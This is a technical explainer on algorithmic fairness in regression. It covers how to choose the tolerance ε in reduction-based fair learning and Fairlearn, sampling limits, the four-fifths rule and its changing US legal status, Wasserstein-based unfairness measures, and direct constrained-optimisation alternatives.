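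The multiplier bound B limits how steep a part of the frontier the algorithm can reach. With this bound, an exact equilibrium minimises the loss plus B times the worst violation. If the frontier's slope at the requested tolerance is no steeper than −B, the result meets the tolerance. Otherwise, the result exceeds the tolerance and lies where the slope has flattened to −B.

In the constant-prediction example, suppose the user asks for ζ = 0.08 but sets B = 0.1. Each student in group b can then have a weight of at most 1.5, so the prediction is 0.364 and group b's loss is 0.095. A smaller ζ would not change this result.

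Setting ε′ = 0 in the slope inequality gives S ≤ (L_c − L₀)/ε, which also shows how large B needs to be. In the two-model example with ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.004/0.05 = 0.08, so B = 1 is more than large enough.

The stopping accuracy ν is measured in units of loss, and the returned loss can be up to 2ν above the best, so ν has to be small compared with the range of losses along the frontier. In the two-model example, the accurate model and the constant differ in loss by only 0.004. With ν = 0.01, the guarantee allows an extra loss of 0.02, five times that range, while ν = 0.0001 allows an extra 0.0002.

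Together, ν and B limit the amount v by which the training gap can exceed ε̂. The stopping rule implies that the returned loss plus Bv is at most V(ε̂) + 2ν, and the slope inequality implies that the returned loss is at least V(ε̂) − Sv. Combining them gives v ≤ 2ν/(B − S) when B > S. For B = 1, S = 0.08 and ν = 0.0001, the excess is at most about 0.0002. This is much tighter than the general bound of (2 + 2ν)/B, but the worst-case number of rounds still grows as (B/ν)².

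The grid spacing α is a distance between scores, so a finer grid allows more distinct predictions but doesn't change the permitted gap. Because the guarantee at every cut-off applies to the rounded predictions, the user should measure disparity on these predictions and use them in practice.

### Settings in Fairlearn

In Fairlearn, `eps` sets B, the bound on the multipliers, not the tolerance, although its documentation entry still begins "Allowed fairness constraint violation". The code uses B = 1/`eps`, so the default of 0.01 gives B = 100.

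Fairlearn 0.5.0 moved the tolerance into the object that defines the constraint. The change log lists `difference_bound` for constraints on differences and a separate argument for constraints on ratios. Both arguments belong to the classification constraints, and Fairlearn's reference lists neither for `BoundedGroupLoss`, the regression constraint.

Setting `difference_bound` therefore doesn't impose the 2019 parity constraint on a numerical score. Turning the label into a yes/no answer and constraining that would enforce parity at only one cut-off. Agarwal and colleagues point out the same limitation in the classification method they used as a baseline.

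`nu` has the same role as ν. If the user does not set it, Fairlearn computes a default from the statistical uncertainty in measuring classification error. Squared-error losses are often much smaller than classification errors, so it makes sense to compare the default with L_c − L₀ and set `nu` by hand if the default is too large.

### How small a tolerance can the data verify?

A sample gives only an estimate of a group's pass rates. For one fixed model and n people drawn at random from a group, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error at all cut-offs at once. With 95 per cent confidence, every measured share is within

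√(ln 40 / (2n))

of the true share. The 40 comes from 2/0.05 and has nothing to do with the number of thresholds.

| People in the group | 95% band around the measured shares |
|---|---|
| 200 | ±0.096 |
| 1,000 | ±0.043 |
| 5,000 | ±0.019 |
| 20,000 | ±0.010 |

With 200 people, a measured gap of 0.01 is compatible with a true gap of about 0.1, even if we know the population's shares exactly, so nobody can verify a tolerance of 0.01 on a group that small. Reducing the margin of error to ±0.01 takes about 18,400 people from that group alone. Checking only one cut-off, chosen in advance, narrows the margin for 200 people, but the usual 95 per cent interval is still ±0.07 if half the group passes.

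Noise also makes the measured disparity too high on average, because disparity is the largest of many gaps. If a score satisfies parity exactly and takes many different values, the measured disparity for a group of 200 in a much larger sample will average roughly 0.06. A small group can therefore look worse treated than a large one just because it is small.

These calculations don't apply to the training data, because the algorithm chose its models partly to make the gaps on those data small. If the training gap is 0.01 for a group of 200, that is partly because the models were fitted to those 200 people, and the gap will usually be larger for new people. So a very small ε̂ can reduce accuracy without making the predictor noticeably fairer to future applicants.

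### A working procedure

The experiments by Agarwal and colleagues suggest a procedure, to which the points above add some checks.

1. **Set data aside.** Agarwal and colleagues used half of each dataset for training and half for testing. A user who intends to pick ε after seeing the test results needs a third part for the final measurement, because the predictor that looks best on the test data was probably also a little lucky. The smallest group needs enough members in every part.

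2. **Fit the two ends.** The unconstrained model and the best constant give L₀, d and L_c. These determine the straight line that the reduction should beat, a sufficient value for B and a sensible scale for ν.

3. **Sweep the tolerance.** Run the algorithm at several values of ε̂, starting just below d. If d is 0.2, the values might be 0.15, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. There is little point in going far below the sampling noise of the smallest group.

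4. **Drop dominated predictors.** A predictor is dominated if another one is at least as good on both loss and disparity and better on one of them. Agarwal and colleagues made this selection on the training data and only then turned to the test data. Selecting on the test data would favour predictors that happened to do well there. If the sweep produces many dominated predictors, the oracle or the stopping accuracy needs attention.

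5. **Measure on held-out data.** For each remaining predictor, calculate the loss and the disparity with confidence intervals. It is best to subtract each person's loss under the unconstrained model from their loss under the fair one and then find the interval for the average difference. Both models are predicting for the same people, so much of the noise cancels. Agarwal and colleagues also plotted losses relative to a baseline, with 95 per cent bands. For a randomised predictor, averaging over the models' probabilities avoids the extra noise of random draws.

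6. **Choose and record.** The record should include the tolerance, the alternatives, the measured losses and disparities with their intervals, the group and cut-off with the worst gap, each group's own loss, and the values of B, ν and N. It should also name whoever made the choice and give the reasons.

The last step is easier with losses in familiar units. In the two-model example, half the squared error rises from 0.005 to 0.007 when the tolerance falls from 0.2 to 0.1. On the four-point grade scale, the typical error rises from 0.40 to 0.47 points, and it would be 0.54 at a tolerance of zero. The frontier shows this trade-off, but the university has to decide whether halving the largest gap is worth an extra 0.07 points of typical error.

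Even when two neighbouring predictors on the frontier have overlapping intervals for disparity, the data may be enough to distinguish them. They often agree about most people, so the difference between their disparities can be more certain than either disparity alone. Resampling the held-out people many times, and calculating both disparities each time, gives a rough idea of how reliable the difference is.

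Agarwal and colleagues intended their algorithms mainly to uncover frontiers. They advise users to analyse any substantial trade-off before accepting it, since it may point to a problem with the data that calls for less biased data or new features. The trade-off was more substantial in the crime data on US communities, for example, and they say it could be a starting point for checking the quality of the data on the two racial subgroups. They also warn that users need to consider the social context, and that it may sometimes be best to avoid a technological intervention altogether.

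Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* similarly notes that gathering data or monitoring the deployed system may be a better way to improve fairness than changing how the model is trained. This matters for choosing ε because a sweep over ε takes the labels and features as given. For example, if a college's records understate how well one group can do, even a very detailed frontier measures the accuracy lost by enforcing fairness against inaccurate grades.

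### Epsilon and the four-fifths rule

It may be tempting to take ε from the US four-fifths rule, which asks for each group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. But the rule limits a ratio, while ε limits a difference. Suppose there are two equally large groups and the tolerance is 0.03. The lowest ratio that the tolerance allows depends on how many people are selected overall:

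| Overall selection rate | Most unequal rates allowed at ε = 0.03 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% and 2% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 13% and 7% | 0.54 |
| 30% | 33% and 27% | 0.82 |
| 90% | 93% and 87% | 0.94 |

When the overall selection rate is 10 per cent, the predictor can satisfy a tolerance that looks strict and still fall far short of the four-fifths ratio. With two equal groups and an overall selection rate r, the tolerance guarantees that ratio only if ε is at most r/9, or about 0.011 when r is 10 per cent. If r is no larger than ε, the tolerance allows one group to have no one selected, so no positive ε can guarantee the four-fifths ratio at every possible cut-off.

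A predictor can also meet the rule but fail a moderate tolerance. Suppose two groups are the same size, and everyone in one group passes while 80 per cent of the other does. The ratio of the pass rates is exactly 0.8, but each group's rate is 0.1 away from the overall rate of 0.9.

The reduction could enforce the ratio directly, because requiring one group's share above z to be at least 0.8 times another's is a linear constraint and can have a multiplier like any other. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) recommends ratios unless the application gives a specific reason to prefer differences. One possible reason is that the score has no fixed cut-off, because ratios become very noisy at cut-offs that few people pass. If four of 200 people pass in one group and two of 200 in another, the ratio is 0.5, but one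 more person passing in the second group would raise it to 0.75.

The rule's legal standing in the United States has weakened considerably. It is part of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to Mondaq, these guidelines require an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact to carry out a formal study to show that the procedure is job-related.

In 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close most pending investigations based only on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Mondaq reported that private individuals could still bring such claims. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines are based on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination.

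OPM, the federal government's personnel office, responded by removing references to the guidelines from its own regulations. In July, National Law Review reported that the commission planned to take final action on rescinding its interpretive rules in November 2026, effective January 2027. The commission said in its description of the plan that other agencies could still interpret and apply the guidelines. By October, the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360.

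Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the statute. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) says that liability for disparate impact will remain, and advises employers to keep monitoring for it. Former leaders of the US equal employment agencies also dispute the Justice Department's opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that many years of Supreme Court decisions allow the law's provisions on intentional discrimination and disparate impact to operate together.

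Neither a small ε nor a ratio above 0.8 establishes that an American employer's hiring score is lawful. According to OPM, the objection to the guidelines is that they encourage "race-conscious decision-making". The parity algorithm uses group membership to set training costs even when the finished model doesn't take it as an input, so whether a tighter tolerance is legally safer depends on how courts treat such training.

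## In what units should unfairness be measured?

In the reduction, epsilon limits a share of people, regardless of how far apart the predictions are. Suppose a model predicts 0.50 for everyone in one group and 0.51 for everyone in the other. At a cut-off of 0.505, everyone in the second group passes and nobody in the first does. The gap between pass rates is 1, the maximum, although the predictions differ by only 0.01, or 0.04 points on the four-point grade scale. A model that predicted 0 for one group and 1 for the other would have the same gap. In both cases, if the groups are equally large, each group's pass rate differs from that of the whole population by 0.5.

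### What the largest gap ignores, and what it guarantees

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, object that this measure stays the same when every prediction is multiplied by a constant. If the predictions are salaries, multiplying them by ten makes the differences between groups ten times as large but doesn't change the largest gap in pass rates. Charpentier and colleagues consider a similar property an advantage of their own threshold constraints, because the result doesn't depend on the scale of the score. Which view is right depends on whether scale matters, as it does for a salary but not for a score that only decides who is above a cut-off.

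The measure can also jump when predictions barely change. If both groups get 0.50 and one group's prediction rises to 0.5001, the gap goes from 0 to 1. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) traces such jumps to measures built on abrupt functions of the prediction, such as passing or failing a cut-off. Rounding predictions to the reduction's grid doesn't reliably prevent them. With 40 thresholds, 0.50 and 0.51 both round down to 0.50, so the gap is 0, but 0.52 and 0.53 round down to 0.50 and 0.525, so the gap is still 1.

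Yet the large gap matters, because if the scholarship office happens to choose a cutoff of 0.505, it will give every scholarship to one group. A limit on the largest gap prevents this, but a limit of 0.01 on the distance between predictions allows it.

### Measures in the units of the prediction

The simplest alternative is the difference in means:

|E[f(X) | A = 1] − E[f(X) | A = 2]|

The difference between two groups' average predictions is in the same units as the predictions. It equals 0.01 if everyone in one group is predicted 0.50 and everyone in the other 0.51. But it misses differences that cancel out in the average. If both groups average 0.65 but only one has anyone above 0.85, it equals zero. Correlation between prediction and group has the same weakness, and it isn't in the units of the prediction because it divides by the predictions' spread.

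Wasserstein distances avoid the cancelling by comparing people of the same rank. Let Q₁(u) be the prediction at rank u in group 1, so that Q₁(0.5) is the group's median, and define Q₂(u) in the same way for group 2. The quantile gap is Δ(u) = Q₁(u) − Q₂(u), and the three common distances summarise it differently:

- W1 is the average of |Δ(u)| over all ranks.
- W2 is the square root of the average of Δ(u)².
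- W∞ (W-infinity) is the largest |Δ(u)|.

W1 is also the smallest average distance that group 1's predictions would have to move to match the distribution of group 2's. For any pair of groups, W1 is at most W2, which is at most W∞.

| Predictions in the two groups | Difference in means | Largest gap in pass rates | W1 | W2 | W∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.50; all 0.51 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
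| Half 0.4, half 0.9; half 0.5, half 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All 0.5; 99% 0.5 and 1% 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

W1 and the largest gap in pass rates both summarize how the gap varies across cut-offs. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) proves that for scores between 0 and 1, W1 equals the average gap when every cut-off is equally likely. In the first row of the table, the gap is 1 for cut-offs between 0.50 and 0.51 and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.01. W1 is a sensible summary for someone who has no idea where the cut-off will be and is willing to average over the possibilities. But offices don't choose cut-offs at random, and a cut-off often falls where many applicants have similar scores and a small shift in predictions changes the most decisions.

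*Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) interprets both measures through the preferences of someone who judges a score before knowing which group they will belong to or how much they will value each possible prediction. Unfairness is then the largest difference between the groups' expected satisfaction, over some family of preferences. If the family consists of preferences that depend only on which side of a cut-off the prediction falls, this is the largest gap in pass rates. If it consists of all preferences for which satisfaction changes no faster than the prediction, it is W1. The paper concludes that there is no objective reason to prefer the largest gap in pass rates. That is true in general, but a particular use, such as a scholarship with a cut-off or a salary proportional to the score, can give a reason to prefer one of the measures.

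Measuring unfairness as a distance in the units of the prediction also gives a direct lower bound on the error under parity. Zhao (2021) proves in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* that under exact parity, the two groups' average absolute errors add up to at least the W1 distance between the distributions of their true labels. If one group's actual grades are 0.1 higher on average, the two errors must sum to at least 0.1, whatever the model.

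A limit on the largest gap in pass rates also limits W1, because W1 is the average gap across cut-offs and can't exceed the largest. With ε = 0.05 in the reduction, two groups' pass rates differ by at most 0.1 at every cut-off, so W1 is at most 0.1. The reverse needs an extra assumption. Zhao shows that if the density of the predictions never exceeds C, a W1 of w guarantees that the largest gap is at most 2√(Cw). For predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, C is 1, so a W1 of 0.01 guarantees only that the largest gap is at most 0.2. Guaranteeing 0.05 would take a W1 of 0.000625. The bound doesn't apply to a decision tree that gives many people the same prediction.

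Reducing a Wasserstein distance can reduce the largest gap by much more than this bound suggests. Zhao trained a neural network on law-school data with a penalty on the W1 distance between the groups' internal features. The largest gap fell from 0.296 without the penalty (overall error 0.034) to 0.116 at a penalty weight of 1 (error 0.030) and 0.048 at a weight of 10 (error 0.035). But at the highest weight, the reported spread over five runs was ±0.059, so anyone who needs a limit on pass rates still has to measure them.

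### How W1, W2 and W∞ distribute the correction

The choice among the Wasserstein distances determines whose predictions change most. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) derives exact formulas for the case of squared error and two groups. The formulas start from the best unconstrained predictor and allow the final predictor to use group membership. Each person keeps their rank within their group, and only the prediction attached to that rank changes.

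Let r₁ and r₂ be the groups' shares of the population, and let Q̄ = r₁Q₁ + r₂Q₂ be the weighted average of their quantile curves. A star marks the original curves. The squared error added by the adjustment is

average of (Q̄* − Q̄)² + r₁r₂ × average of (Δ* − Δ)²

where both averages run over all ranks. The fairness constraint involves only the gap Δ, so changing Q̄ would add error without making the predictor any fairer. The best solution leaves Q̄ alone and chooses the Δ closest to the original gap that meets the tolerance. The adjusted curves are then

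Q₁ = Q̄* + r₂Δ and Q₂ = Q̄* − r₁Δ

If the original gap is already within the tolerance, nothing changes. Otherwise, each distance gives a simple rule:

- **W1: soft-thresholding.** Subtract the same amount from the size of the gap at every rank, and set gaps smaller than that amount to zero. Choose the amount so that the average remaining gap equals ε.
- **W2: shrinkage.** Multiply the gap at every rank by ε divided by the original W2.
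- **W∞: clipping.** Reduce every gap larger than ε to ε and leave the others unchanged.

The adjusted curves must increase with rank and stay within the prediction range. Wang and colleagues prove that they do under all three rules if the original curves meet both conditions.

Suppose two equally large groups have a quantile gap of 0.1 over half the ranks and 0.5 over the rest, and ε is 0.2. The original W1 is 0.3, so soft-thresholding subtracts 0.1 from every gap. The original W2 is √0.13, or about 0.361, so shrinkage multiplies every gap by about 0.555. With equal groups, r₁r₂ is 1/4, so the added squared error is a quarter of the average squared change in the gap.

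| Constraint | Gap over the first half of the ranks | Gap over the other half | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| W1 ≤ 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0025 |
| W2 ≤ 0.2 | 0.055 | 0.277 | 0.0064 |
| W∞ ≤ 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0113 |
| Exact parity | 0 | 0 | 0.0325 |

At a rank where the original predictions are 0.8 and 0.3, W1 changes them to 0.75 and 0.35, W2 to about 0.69 and 0.41, and W∞ to 0.65 and 0.45. Exact parity gives both people 0.55. W1 removes the small gaps completely but does little for the people with large ones, while W∞ leaves the small gaps and does more to reduce the large ones.

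W1 is never larger than W∞, so the same ε is a looser requirement for W1. The rise in added error from W1 to W∞ therefore doesn't show that W1 is the better measure. If each distance must instead be halved, the added errors in the example are much closer, at about 0.0063 for W1, 0.0081 for W2 and 0.0078 for W∞.

Wang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on simulated data, with 2,000 people in two equally likely groups and 50 repetitions. At half the original distance, the mean squared error was 1.56 for W1, 1.55 for W2 and 1.39 for W∞. This order of errors differs from the one in the example, and they don't claim a general ranking of the three distances. In a second simulation, with an extra group difference in the upper tail, halving the largest gap by clipping left about 62 per cent of ranks unchanged in a representative run.

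By these formulas, the smaller group's predictions also change more. If group 1 makes up 90 per cent of the population, r₂ is 0.1, and closing a gap of 0.5 moves group 1's predictions by 0.05 and group 2's by 0.45. Chzhen and Schreuder point out that weighting the groups equally would instead move each group's predictions by half the gap. Equal weighting no longer minimises the average error over the whole population.

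### A tolerance relative to the original unfairness

It can be hard to say whether a W2 distance of 0.2 is acceptable. Chzhen and Schreuder therefore set the tolerance relative to the unfairness of the unconstrained predictor. They define the unfairness U(f) as the weighted average of the squared W2 distances between each group's predictions and a common distribution, which is chosen to make this average as small as possible. With two groups weighted by their population shares r₁ and r₂, U(f) is r₁r₂ times the squared W2 distance between the two groups' predictions.

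The constraint is U(f) ≤ κU(f*), where f* is the best unconstrained predictor and κ is the fraction of its unfairness that may remain. If the predictions have continuous distributions and the predictor may use group membership, the smallest possible added squared error is

(1 − √κ)² × U(f*)

At κ = 0, this minimum is the error added by requiring exact parity, which equals the original unfairness U(f*). For each κ, the predictor that achieves the minimum gives each person √κ times their original prediction plus (1 − √κ) times their prediction under exact parity.

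Halving the unfairness U increases prediction loss by only about 8.6 per cent as much as exact parity does. Because U is in squared units, this reduces the W2 distance by only 29 per cent, and in the example it leaves gaps of about 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the W2 distance requires κ = 1/4 and increases the loss by a quarter as much as exact parity does. Wang and colleagues found almost this ratio in their first simulation.

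For two groups, the relative tolerance gives the same predictors as shrinkage under W2, with the tolerance written as a fraction. In the example, ε = 0.2 corresponds to κ of about 0.31. The fraction makes the increase in error easy to predict, but it doesn't show how large the remaining gap is. At κ = 1/4, a model with an original gap of 0.5 at every rank may keep a gap of 0.25, while one with an original gap of 0.1 must reduce it to 0.05. So it makes sense to report the remaining distance as well as κ.

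### Parity at chosen cut-offs or in the tail

Charpentier and colleagues still measure unfairness in shares of people, but constrain it only at chosen thresholds. Under squared error, the best predictor starts from the unconstrained prediction and adds a fixed penalty, which differs by group, for staying on one side of the threshold.

This charge changes the predictions of people close to the cut-off and leaves the others unchanged. For example, suppose too few people in group 2 pass 0.6, and the charge is large enough to move a prediction by up to 0.05. Everyone in group 2 with an original prediction between 0.55 and 0.6 then gets a prediction just above 0.6. The pass rates match at 0.6, but none of these people would pass a cut-off of 0.62. Charpentier and colleagues warn that badly chosen cut-offs can hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution or allow superficial compliance. They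 recommend publishing the cut-offs and checking how the results change with different ones.

Le Nhat and colleagues instead require fairness across the whole region of predictions above a threshold c. In every group, a fixed share p of the predictions must be at or below c, and the predictions above c must have the same distribution across groups.

Suppose a hospital wants to monitor the 10 per cent of patients at highest risk, with c = 0.7 and p = 0.9. Above rank 0.9, the best predictor under squared error gives both groups the weighted average of their original predictions at that rank, or a value just above c if the average is not above c. If two equally large groups have predictions of 0.85 and 0.75 at rank 0.95, both get 0.80. Below rank 0.9, patients keep their original predictions, capped at 0.7. A patient at rank 0.88 with an original prediction of 0.74 therefore gets 0.70 and misses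 the monitoring. The hospital would need to decide whether monitoring equal shares of both groups justifies lowering that patient's reported risk.

### Which measures fit the reduction

The reduction of Agarwal and colleagues needs constraints that are linear in a randomised predictor, meaning that a mixture's value is the average of its models' values. The pass-rate gap at each threshold and the group means have this property, but distances such as W1 don't. Suppose one model predicts 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 2, and another does the reverse. Each has a W1 of 0.2, but an equal mixture gives everyone 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, so its W1 is zero.

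The largest gap in pass rates isn't linear either, since it falls from 1 to 0 in the same example. But limiting it is equivalent to limiting the signed gap at every threshold, and each signed gap is linear. A measure therefore fits the reduction if its limit can be written as a short list of linear constraints. For two groups compared directly on a grid of 40 thresholds, the lists have these lengths:

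| Limited quantity | Linear constraints |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 2 |
| Gap in pass rates at chosen cut-offs or in the tail | 2 for each cut-off |
| Largest gap in pass rates | 80 |
| W∞, with a tolerance of 0.2 | 64 |
| W1 | about 1.1 trillion |
| W2, or a fraction of the original U | no short list |

The difference in group means is an especially easy measure to handle when the loss is half the squared error. A multiplier λ that penalizes group 1's mean for being too high adds (λ/p₁)u to the loss of a prediction u in group 1, where p₁ is the group's share, and subtracts (λ/p₂)u in group 2. Completing the square shows that this is equivalent to lowering every label in group 1 by λ/p₁ and raising every label in group 2 by λ/p₂. Ordinary least squares on the shifted labels then gives the exact best response for a linear model, as long as its predictions stay between 0 and 1. This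 approach needs no grid, but it enforces only equal averages. A limit on the covariance between prediction and group is also linear, but a limit on their correlation isn't, because the spread of a mixture's predictions isn't the average of the models' spreads.

Localised constraints work with this method if they fix the threshold. For example, requiring half of each group's predictions to be below 0.6 is a linear constraint. Requiring the groups to have equal medians without specifying the median is nonlinear, because the median of a mixture of models is generally not the average of the models' medians.

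W∞ fits for a less obvious reason. Two groups are within ε of each other at every rank exactly when

P[f(X) ≥ z + ε | A = 1] ≤ P[f(X) ≥ z | A = 2] for every z

and the same holds with the groups exchanged. These are linear constraints on pass rates, and the reduction could give each one a multiplier. However, the small violations that the algorithm allows would be in shares of people. If 1 per cent of a group ends up outside the limit, their predictions could still be much more than ε away from those of their counterparts.

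On the grid, W1 is the average absolute gap in pass rates. Limiting it means limiting the average of the 40 gaps under every combination of plus and minus signs, which gives 2⁴⁰ constraints. An algorithm could easily use the signs of the current gaps to find the most violated constraint, but the 2019 algorithm stores a multiplier for every constraint from the start. W2 doesn't provide a simple list of constraints to search, because it squares differences between quantiles, and the quantiles of a mixture aren't averages of the models' quantiles. Users who want to limit W2 would do better to put the distance into the training objective or adjust a fitted model.

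## How do reductions compare with direct constrained optimisation?

Direct constrained optimisation adds a fairness constraint or an unfairness penalty to the training problem for one model class, then solves for the model's parameters. A reduction changes only the data that an ordinary learner receives. A direct method needs a solver for the combined problem, but that solver can use the structure of the model, and for some linear models the solution is a single formula.

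How hard a fairness constraint is to enforce depends mostly on how much of the distribution of predictions it covers. Equal group averages are easy to enforce in a linear model, but equal distributions are hard to enforce, whether directly or through the reduction.

### Equal averages in a linear model

Calders et al. (2013) and Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016) worked on linear least squares with constraints such as zero correlation between the prediction and the protected attribute. Let w be the coefficients, Σ the covariance matrix of the features, and g the list of each feature's covariance with the attribute. The prediction's covariance with the attribute is gᵀw, so zero correlation is one linear equation, gᵀw = 0. If ŵ is the ordinary least-squares solution, the best model that satisfies the equation is

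w = ŵ − Σ⁻¹g · (gᵀŵ)/(gᵀΣ⁻¹g)

This takes one fit, gives a single set of coefficients and meets the condition exactly on the training data. With two groups, both get the same average prediction.

However, the coefficients can look strange. Suppose a model uses two uncorrelated features with unit variance, a test score and a school grade. Their correlations with the group label are 0.5 and 0.25, and ordinary least squares gives each a coefficient of 0.1. The formula changes the coefficients to −0.02 and 0.04. A better test score now lowers a student's prediction, because the model uses test scores to cancel the group difference in school grades. The predictions keep only a tenth of their original variance.

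Two groups with equal average predictions can still pass a given cut-off at very different rates. In *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025) call equal averages weak parity and equal distributions strong parity. For linear models with normally distributed features, they split the W2-based unfairness U into the variance of the group means and the variance of the group standard deviations. With two groups, zero correlation between predictions and group membership removes only the first part. In this setting, if both groups average 0.65 and their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.05, about 24 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second pass a cut-off of 0.72.

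### Limits and penalties that allow some difference

Komiyama et al. (2018) allow limited correlation, which makes the problem a nonconvex quadratic programme because correlation divides the covariance by the spread of the predictions. Suppose the prediction is w₁A + w₂U, where U is unrelated to the protected attribute A and both have unit variance. The coefficients (1, 2) and (1, −2) each give a correlation of about 0.45 with A, but their average, (1, 0), gives a correlation of 1. Both models therefore satisfy a limit of 0.45, while the model halfway between them does not. The set of allowed models is not convex, so a convex solver can't handle it.

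The squared error and the correlation limit are both quadratic in the coefficients. Under mild conditions, a standard result in optimisation gives an exact solution for a quadratic objective with one quadratic constraint. The reduction has no equivalent, because a limit on correlation isn't linear.

Berk et al. (2017) use convex penalties instead. They compare every person in one group with every person in the other and give more weight to pairs whose true outcomes are close. Writing d(yᵢ, yⱼ) for that weight, the group penalty is

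[(1/(n₁n₂)) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)(f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))]²

where i runs over group 1 and j over group 2. A stricter version, for individual fairness, squares each difference before averaging, so that differences in opposite directions can't cancel.

If every pair has the same weight, the group penalty is the squared difference between the groups' average predictions. The individual penalty adds the variance of the predictions within each group, so it reaches zero only when everybody gets the same prediction. In the earlier example, with predictions of 0.4 and 0.9 in one group and 0.5 and 0.8 in the other, the group penalty is zero and the individual penalty is 0.085.

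Because both penalties are convex for a linear model, a solver can find the best coefficients for any penalty weight. But the weight doesn't directly set how large a gap is allowed, so a user who wants a gap below 0.05 has to try several weights and measure the gap each time.

### Kernel regression

Kernel methods fit curves by running a linear model on a very large set of transformed features, and their training problem stays convex. Oneto, Donini and Pontil add a fairness constraint to kernel regression in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*. They divide the outcomes into K intervals. Among people whose outcomes lie in the same interval, the share whose predictions also fall in that interval should be the same in every group.

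Unlike statistical parity, this criterion allows higher predictions for a group that earns higher grades, as long as students with similar grades get equally accurate predictions in both groups.

The shares are not convex in the model's parameters, so the method replaces them with averages. Within each outcome interval, the groups must have nearly the same average prediction. A single interval covering all outcomes gives the equal-averages constraint again.

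Oneto and colleagues prove that the best constrained model on the training data is close to the best one for the population in both loss and unfairness. For common kernel classes, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The guarantee applies to the original shares only if the averages approximate them well. Oneto and colleagues measured the approximation error at 0.02 to 0.04, which is not negligible compared with the final unfairness scores of 0.06 to 0.19.

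They tested the method on the Communities and Crime data and on records of 5,000 students at the University of Genoa, with sex as the protected attribute. These results are for K = 10 and models that don't see the protected attribute:

| Kernel regression | Crime: error (%) | Crime: unfairness | Students: error (%) | Students: unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen for accuracy | 8.7 | 0.18 | 12.2 | 0.19 |
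| Settings chosen for fairness among accurate models | 8.9 | 0.17 | 13.7 | 0.12 |
| The same, with the constraint | 9.0 | 0.11 | 14.1 | 0.06 |

On the student data, more than half of the improvement came from choosing better settings, such as the amount of smoothing, without any constraint. Tuning these settings is an easy step to try before any of the more elaborate methods.

Using 20 intervals lowered the unfairness on the crime data from 0.11 to 0.04, but raised the error from 9.0 to 14.8 per cent. Part of the drop in unfairness may be artificial, because predictions in every group land in a narrower interval less often, which leaves less room for the groups' shares to differ.

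### Matching whole distributions

Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie (2024), in *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance*, compare full distributions. They also turn the problem around. The user sets how much accuracy to give up, and the method minimises the Wasserstein distance between the groups:

minimise the largest distance between any two groups,

subject to average loss ≤ (1 + ε) × the lowest possible loss

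Here ε caps the extra loss and is not a fairness tolerance. With ε = 0.1, the average loss may be up to 10 per cent above its minimum. This suits an organisation that has decided how much accuracy it will give up but not what distance is acceptable.

Ye and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, even when predictions are linear in the coefficients. The problem is hard because the distance compares people of the same rank, and the ranks change with the coefficients. An exact solver has to search over the possible orders using yes/no variables. On synthetic data with ten features, their best exact formulation took 9 seconds for 40 people and 17 minutes for 60. It finished within an hour on only one of the eight larger problems, which had up to 100 people.

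For realistic datasets, they use an alternating method:

1. Start with the model that has the lowest loss.
2. Sort each group's predictions and pair people of the same rank.
3. Keep the pairs fixed, and find the coefficients that minimise the differences within pairs while respecting the cap on loss.
4. Sort again with the new coefficients, and repeat until the distance stops falling.

Step 3 is a convex problem for a linear model with a convex loss. The distance never rises, because step 3 finds the best coefficients for the current pairs and sorting gives the pairs with the smallest differences. The method can still stop at a suboptimal solution. Ye and colleagues leave open how fast it converges and how good its solutions are.

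They do provide lower bounds on the distance, which show how far a particular run could be from the best. One bound uses only the group averages, and a tighter one adds the standard deviations. If the predictions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in one group and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 in the other, the squared W2 distance is 0.0367. The difference in averages accounts for 0.0100 of this, and the averages and standard deviations together account for 0.0363. A constraint on averages alone would therefore miss most of the unfairness in this example, and adding the standard deviations would capture nearly all of it.

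On the synthetic data, the alternating method took about 15 seconds for 3,000 people, and its result was within about 1 per cent of the tighter bound. For 100 people it took less than a second, but the gap to the bound was 6.6 per cent.

### Gradient training with multipliers

Solvers can rarely find the best parameters for a neural network, so training adjusts the parameters in small steps using the gradient of the loss. Direct methods for networks keep the Lagrangian but take a small step for the multipliers after each small step for the network, instead of waiting for a complete fit. Training can therefore take about as long as a single ordinary run.

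Constraints on pass rates are hard to enforce with gradients because a small change in a prediction usually doesn't move anyone past a cut-off, so the gradient of a pass rate is zero almost everywhere. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, by Cotter and co-authors, handles this with proxy constraints. Its method trains the network on a smooth substitute for the pass rate and updates the multipliers using the actual pass rate.

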